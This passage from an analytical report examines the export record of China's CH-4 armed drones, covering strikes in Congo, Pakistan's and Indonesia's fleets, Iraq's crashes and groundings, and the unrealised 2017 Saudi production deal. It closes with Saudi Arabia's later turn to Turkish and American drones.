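The Congolese government has used drones against M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports. A drone strike killed two M23 commanders in January 2024, and another killed the group's spokesman, Willy Ngoma, in February 2026. In March 2026, an apparent Congolese drone strike on the city of Goma killed several people, including a French humanitarian worker. The CH-4 is the only large armed drone that Drone Wars UK records in Congolese hands, so it is the most likely aircraft to have carried out the attacks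 on the commanders. This is an inference, because Congo has other strike aircraft and smaller drones can also kill individuals. The CH-4's role in the Goma strike is even less certain, because both sides use drones there and the Congolese government's responsibility is not firmly established.

### Pakistan, Indonesia and Myanmar

Pakistan's five CH-4s are unusually well documented because they appeared in trade records. Dominguez found the shipment in import logs and reported in *Pakistan receives five CH-4 UAVs from China* that ALIT delivered the drones on 15 January 2021. Shephard Media's *Pakistan is confirmed as CH-4 UAV importer* adds that the shipment contained 21 pieces of cargo and names the Pakistan Army as the operator. The logs do not show whether the drones were CH-4As, which only carry out reconnaissance, or armed CH-4Bs. Drone Wars UK counts them as armed and places them near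 the Indian border, but records no strikes.

Pakistan has used the related Burraq in combat. It announced the drone's first strike in September 2015 and a night-time strike in Waziristan a month later. Little public information about the Burraq's use has appeared since.

Indonesia's CH-4s became operational in 2021. Drone Wars UK counts six, while the LSE study lists eight Chinese drones of unspecified type. Neither mentions combat use or crashes. In September 2022, Indonesia cancelled its own armed drone, the Elang Hitam (Black Eagle), after at least seven years of work. It then signed a contract for 12 Turkish Anka-S drones and received the first in September 2025. These may replace the CH-4s or fly alongside them.

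Myanmar's record is the hardest to establish. Drone Wars UK does not list it as an operator of armed MALE drones, but the LSE study counts 12 Chinese drones there, and Horowitz had listed it among China's armed drone customers by 2017. Binder reports that the army flew CH-3s over protests after it seized power in February 2021, possibly to watch the crowds or to intimidate them. This is reasonable evidence that Myanmar has the aircraft, but it does not show that they carried weapons over the protests or link them to any of the military's later air strikes.

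### How much of the trouble was the aircraft?

The strongest evidence against the CH-4 is that eight of Iraq's 20 crashed within about five years of flying. By comparison, France has had two crashes among the 12 Reapers it has acquired since 2014, though this comparison is rough because it doesn't account for flying hours. The coalition's figure for Iraq doesn't include the causes of the crashes. ISIS had few weapons that could reach a drone at medium altitude, but pilot error, a lost data link and mechanical failure are all possible.

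A Takshashila Institution study of Chinese arms exports names the CH-4B and the VT-4 tank as two widely exported Chinese weapons that have proved deficient for several buyers. For the CH-4B, it cites the crashes, groundings and disposals in Jordan, Iraq and Algeria. Bad luck probably doesn't explain problems in three countries, especially since Algeria's losses seem to have happened in training. The equipment also had known weaknesses. Binder reports that China lagged in the gyroscopic systems that steady a drone's sensors and produce a sharp picture.

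The groundings may not have been due to the drones themselves, because Iraq had trouble keeping almost all its aircraft flying. Its fleet of more than 10 American-made ScanEagles, a much smaller surveillance drone, flew only two sorties between March and the end of June 2019. The coalition blamed a lapse in maintenance contracts, signal interference and the absence of Iraqi personnel who were training in the United States. In early 2021, Iraq's Su-25 attack jets did not fly because the country lacked parts and money.

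Support contracts made a large difference, and a Reaper without spare parts would have been as useless to Iraq as a CH-4. The Lead Inspector General found that Iraqi aircraft with support arranged through the US government were "notably more effective" than those without. Iraq's F-16s were 66 per cent mission capable in early 2023, but they still relied on private contractors, and Lockheed Martin's withdrawal of its staff in 2021 had raised fears that the whole fleet would become unflyable.

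This does not entirely excuse the maker. Wong describes Chinese companies as selling fully integrated reconnaissance and strike packages, and a buyer would reasonably expect to receive parts. It is unclear whether Iraq failed to pay or China failed to deliver. Either way, an aircraft that costs a fraction of a Reaper is worse value if it is grounded for three years.

Iraq's second purchase is the best evidence in CAAA's favour, since the Iraqis knew the CH-4's faults better than anyone. It doesn't prove they were satisfied, because they already had crews trained on Chinese equipment and a new contract with the manufacturer, and they may have had few alternatives. Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia all turned to Turkish drones, though perhaps to supplement their Caihongs rather than replace them.

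CAAA may know why the aircraft crashed. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, told Binder that the "vast majority" of China's agreements require technical data to go back to China.

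## What came of the 2017 deal to build Caihong drones in Saudi Arabia?

In March 2017 CASC agreed to make drones in Saudi Arabia with the kingdom's national science agency. There is no public evidence that a Saudi factory has ever completed a Caihong drone, but neither side appears to have announced that the plan was cancelled.

### Saudi Arabia's first Chinese drones

By then Saudi Arabia already had Chinese drones. Drone Wars UK says the kingdom ordered two CH-4s and up to five Wing Loongs in 2014, and deliveries began in 2015. SIPRI's figures, as republished by the website Weapons Reputation, are higher: five CH-4s delivered in 2015, 15 Wing Loong Is by 2017 and 50 Wing Loong IIs by 2019. Only five of those 70 aircraft are Caihongs. If Madhavan's total of 85 for Saudi Arabia includes the same 65 Wing Loongs, at most 20 of the 85 can be Caihongs. That makes it even harder to find in SIPRI's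 numbers the 200 drones that CAAA says it has exported.

In February 2017, Saudi Arabia displayed a CH-4 with what looked like missiles and guided bombs at a ceremony for its new F-15 fighters. RUSI's *Saudi Arabia*, a profile from a London defence think tank, however, suggests that the country's CH-4s may be the unarmed version. The drone on display also had a bulge on its nose that could hold a satellite antenna, according to Janes' *Saudi Arabia to build Chinese UAVs* (2017). With a satellite link, a CH-4 can fly more than 1,000 km from its ground station, compared with about 150 km without one.

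Saudi Arabia has led a military intervention in Yemen against the Houthi movement since March 2015. By October 2016 it had two Wing Loongs at Sharurah, near the Yemeni border, and one was seen downed in Yemen almost immediately. Several more Wing Loongs and CH-4s have crashed there since. The United Arab Emirates fought in the same coalition and also flew Chinese drones, so photographs of wreckage seldom show whose aircraft it was. Weapons Reputation's *Weapons Transferred to the Houthi Militia*, for example, labels a Wing Loong that came down in December 2019 as Saudi but marks the identification as unverified.

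RUSI also leaves open who owned a CH-4 filmed crashing in August 2018, apparently after a shoulder-launched missile hit it. Saudi Arabia was more likely the owner, because there is no good evidence that the UAE has CH-4s.

The Saudis do not seem to have used their Chinese drones much. RUSI found little evidence of regular Wing Loong operations over Yemen, where most observers attributed suspected drone strikes to the UAE or the CIA. The Chinese aircraft could not share data with the Saudi air force's Western fighters, radar planes and command system, so their crews had to work largely apart from the main air campaign. Regional commanders also seem to have wanted drones partly for status. This assessment relies partly on anonymous interviews from 2018.

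A factory made more sense as industrial policy, because Saudi Arabia wants to spend at least half of its defence budget at home by 2030 under its Vision 2030 programme.

### The agreements of February and March 2017

ALIT, CASC's marketing company, signed the first agreement with TAQNIA, a technology company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese drone factory in Saudi Arabia first in Middle East* describes it as a protocol for a production line, signed in February 2017 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi.

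Israel Defense's *Behind the Chinese Drone Factory in Saudi Arabia* gives the date as February 2016 and places the agreement that followed in March 2016. Both dates are a year too early. IDEX takes place in odd-numbered years, and the same article lists a drone-manufacturing partnership among the deals from King Salman's visit to China in March 2017.

On 16 March 2017, during that visit, the president of the King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST) and the chairman of CASC signed a partnership agreement to manufacture drones. Quwa's *Saudi Arabia will license-produce Chinese armed drones* left open whether the two agreements were related. Shephard Media's *Saudi factory to churn out Chinese UCAVs* reports that the second agreement firmed up the first, which is plausible because TAQNIA and KACST had worked together before.

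KACST gave no details. The fullest public description came from Ali Mohammed al-Ghamdi, chief executive of TAQNIA's aircraft subsidiary, Taqnia Aeronautics. According to Janes, he wrote on Twitter that Saudi Arabia would make CH-series drones for military and civilian use and market them to other countries in the region. Defense News (2017) suggests that the factory could also service CH-4s for Iraq, Jordan and other operators.

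Reporters generally assumed that the factory would make the CH-4, although RUSI also mentions the CH-5. In its announcement, KACST did not give the models, number of aircraft, price, site or opening date, or say how much technology China would transfer. "Manufacture" could mean assembling kits from China or making engines, sensors and flight-control software, and the latter would teach Saudi engineers much more.

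The value of the drone agreement is unknown. The $65 billion figure often cited alongside it is the total for all the agreements made during the king's visit, which also covered energy, culture and education.

Saudi media reported in early 2017 that the kingdom would buy 300 Chinese drones for about $10 billion. AIN's *Saudi Arabia Buying and Building Chinese Armed Drones* (2017) identifies these as Wing Loong IIs, which CASC does not make, and treats the KACST agreement separately. In later accounts, the purchase became a production target. RUSI describes a licence to build up to 300 Wing Loongs, while Mitzer and Oliemans (2022), in *Vision 2030*, an article for the weapons-tracking blog Oryx, mention reports of a plan for 300 CH-4Bs over ten years.

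The original report is doubtful too. It implies a price of about $33 million per drone, more than a Reaper costs, and the SIPRI data show an order for only 50 Wing Loong IIs in 2017.

### Did a factory open?

KACST reported finishing the first stage of a drone factory. In Arab News' *First stage of Saudi drone factory complete*, Khaled Al-Hussan, who oversaw the project for KACST, says the plant will make military and civilian drones, which Taqnia Aeronautics will market. KACST and Taqnia were also the Saudi partners in the Chinese agreements, so this may have been the same project. But the article lists the Saudi Saqr-1 among the drones the plant would make, and finishing the first stage doesn't show that production began.

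The Saqr-1 is probably not a version of the CH-4. KACST unveiled it on 11 May 2017, eight weeks after the March agreement with CASC. It had already gone through several trials by then, so it is very unlikely to have resulted from that agreement. *Saudi Arabia Launches New Drone Program* (Shay, 2017) discusses the drone and the agreement together but does not describe any shared technology.

Mitzer and Oliemans trace the design to the Bateleur, a drone from the South African company Denel Dynamics. They say the American company UAVOS had been developing the Saqr-1 with KACST since at least 2012. Chinese parts or advice could still have gone into it, but there is no evidence that they did. No version had entered service by September 2022.

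SIPRI's database should in principle include any Caihongs that Saudi Arabia built under licence. The SIPRI data that Weapons Reputation republishes run to 2019 and show no CH drones for Saudi Arabia after the five delivered in 2015. A South China Morning Post summary of Saudi purchases, also based on SIPRI, lists the same five. SIPRI could have missed a small or secret production run.

RUSI's profile refers at one point to Wing Loongs and CH-4s "now being produced by Saudi Arabia". This is weak evidence of local production, because the profile elsewhere calls it an ambition and does not identify a plant or any aircraft built there.

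Mitzer and Oliemans concluded in September 2022 that the plan for a CH-4 production line and regional maintenance centre had apparently not been carried out. They also questioned whether anyone had ever signed such an agreement. KACST announced the signing of the partnership, so they were too sceptical about that, but it is fair to doubt the 300 aircraft.

There is no sign that a Saudi maintenance centre helped Iraq with its grounded CH-4s. CAAA says it has delivered two assembly lines abroad, and one could be in Saudi Arabia, but the claim does not confirm this. The project may have stalled, or it may have ended or continued without any public announcement.

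Other Chinese companies have since made drone agreements with Saudi organisations, and it is easy to mistake these for the CASC factory:

- In 2019 KACST and the Chinese company Tengden announced a plan to make the large TB001 drone in Saudi Arabia as the Al-Eqab. By 2022 it was unclear whether the Saudis were still pursuing it.
- In March 2022 the Saudi electronics company ACES signed an agreement with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. The headline of Saudi Gazette's *Saudi-Chinese pact to build drone factory in Kingdom* (2022) suggests whole aircraft, but the agreement was to manufacture drone payload systems.
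- Defence Security Asia's *China–Saudi $5 Billion Wing Loong-3 Drone Factory Deal Signals Major Shift* describes a reported agreement with AVIC to assemble 48 Wing Loong-3s a year in Jeddah. This claim needs better confirmation.

### Was it the third CH-4 plant abroad?

Defense News calls the planned Saudi facility CASC's third CH-4 factory outside China, after ones in Pakistan and Myanmar, but the evidence for those two is poor.

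Pakistan may well have made a Caihong, but it was probably the CH-3, built as the Burraq. The CH-3 has about half the take-off weight of the CH-4, so a factory for one could not simply switch to the other. Pakistan also imported CH-4s nearly four years after the Defense News article, which would be odd if it already had a factory for them, unless they came as kits for that factory to assemble.

The evidence for a plant in Myanmar is even weaker. Even the country's imported CH-3s are poorly documented. Defense News gives no location or output for a plant there, and Israel Defense mentions plants only in Pakistan. The claim may have started when someone confused the CH-3 with the CH-4. If the Burraq is a licensed CH-3, Pakistan is the best-supported case of Caihong production outside China.

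### Saudi Arabia turns to Türkiye and the United States

Saudi Arabia eventually began making an armed drone of Turkish, not Chinese, design. It bought the Karayel-SU from the company now called Lentatek and used it over Yemen, where photographs and video confirm the loss of at least four. The Saudi company Intra makes a version called the Haboob with important components from Lentatek. Robert Czulda, writing for the Stimson Center in 2024, says Saudi production began in 2020, whereas Mitzer and Oliemans expected it to begin in mid-2022 after a pandemic delay.

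A much larger Turkish deal followed in July 2023, when Saudi Arabia agreed to buy Akinci drones for its air force and navy. Haluk Bayraktar, the head of Baykar, which makes the Akinci, called it the biggest defence and aviation export contract in Türkiye's history. Baykar did not disclose the number of aircraft or the price.

The plans for local production were far more specific than those of 2017. On 6 August 2023 the state-owned Saudi Arabian Military Industries (SAMI) signed a memorandum with Baykar, and another Saudi company signed memorandums with the Turkish makers of the Akinci drone's cameras and guided weapons. SAMI said Saudi industry would produce up to 70 per cent of the Akincis for the Saudi military. According to Binnie's *Local production agreements signed for Saudi Bayraktar Akinci UAVs*, Saudi companies would build the airframes, electrical systems and ground equipment, and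 assemble, test and maintain the aircraft.

A later contract covered technology transfer and joint production, but Saudi industry was still far from the 70 per cent target. Czulda found that many products labelled "Saudi Made" at a 2024 Riyadh arms fair were foreign technology assembled in the kingdom. He expected the air force to receive its first Akinci by 2026. Baykar reported in September 2026 that Saudi naval personnel had completed their Akinci training, but Drone Wars UK had recorded no delivery by November.

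Saudi Arabia has also asked for large American drones. Stone and Catchpole report that it requested more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025 and that the US policy change that September cleared the way for a sale. In Breaking Defense's *Saudi Arabia in talks to buy as many as 200 MQ-9 drones* (2025), a spokesman for the manufacturer, General Atomics, says the talks could cover up to 200 aircraft, as part of the $142 billion in arms deals that President Trump announced during his visit to the Gulf that May.

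The MQ-9 would solve one of the problems that RUSI identified with the Chinese drones, because it could work with the kingdom's other American aircraft. But it might not survive any better over Yemen. Media reports in 2025 said the Houthis had shot down seven American MQ-9s in six weeks.

By November 2025 the talks covered up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, jet-powered drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said the deal was "still in the works" and that Saudi Arabia would produce some of the Gambits locally, according to Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*. In September 2026 the US State Department approved a separate $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35 fighters to the kingdom, as Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026)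 reports. In early December 2026 there was still no public sign of US approval or a signed contract for the MQ-9s.
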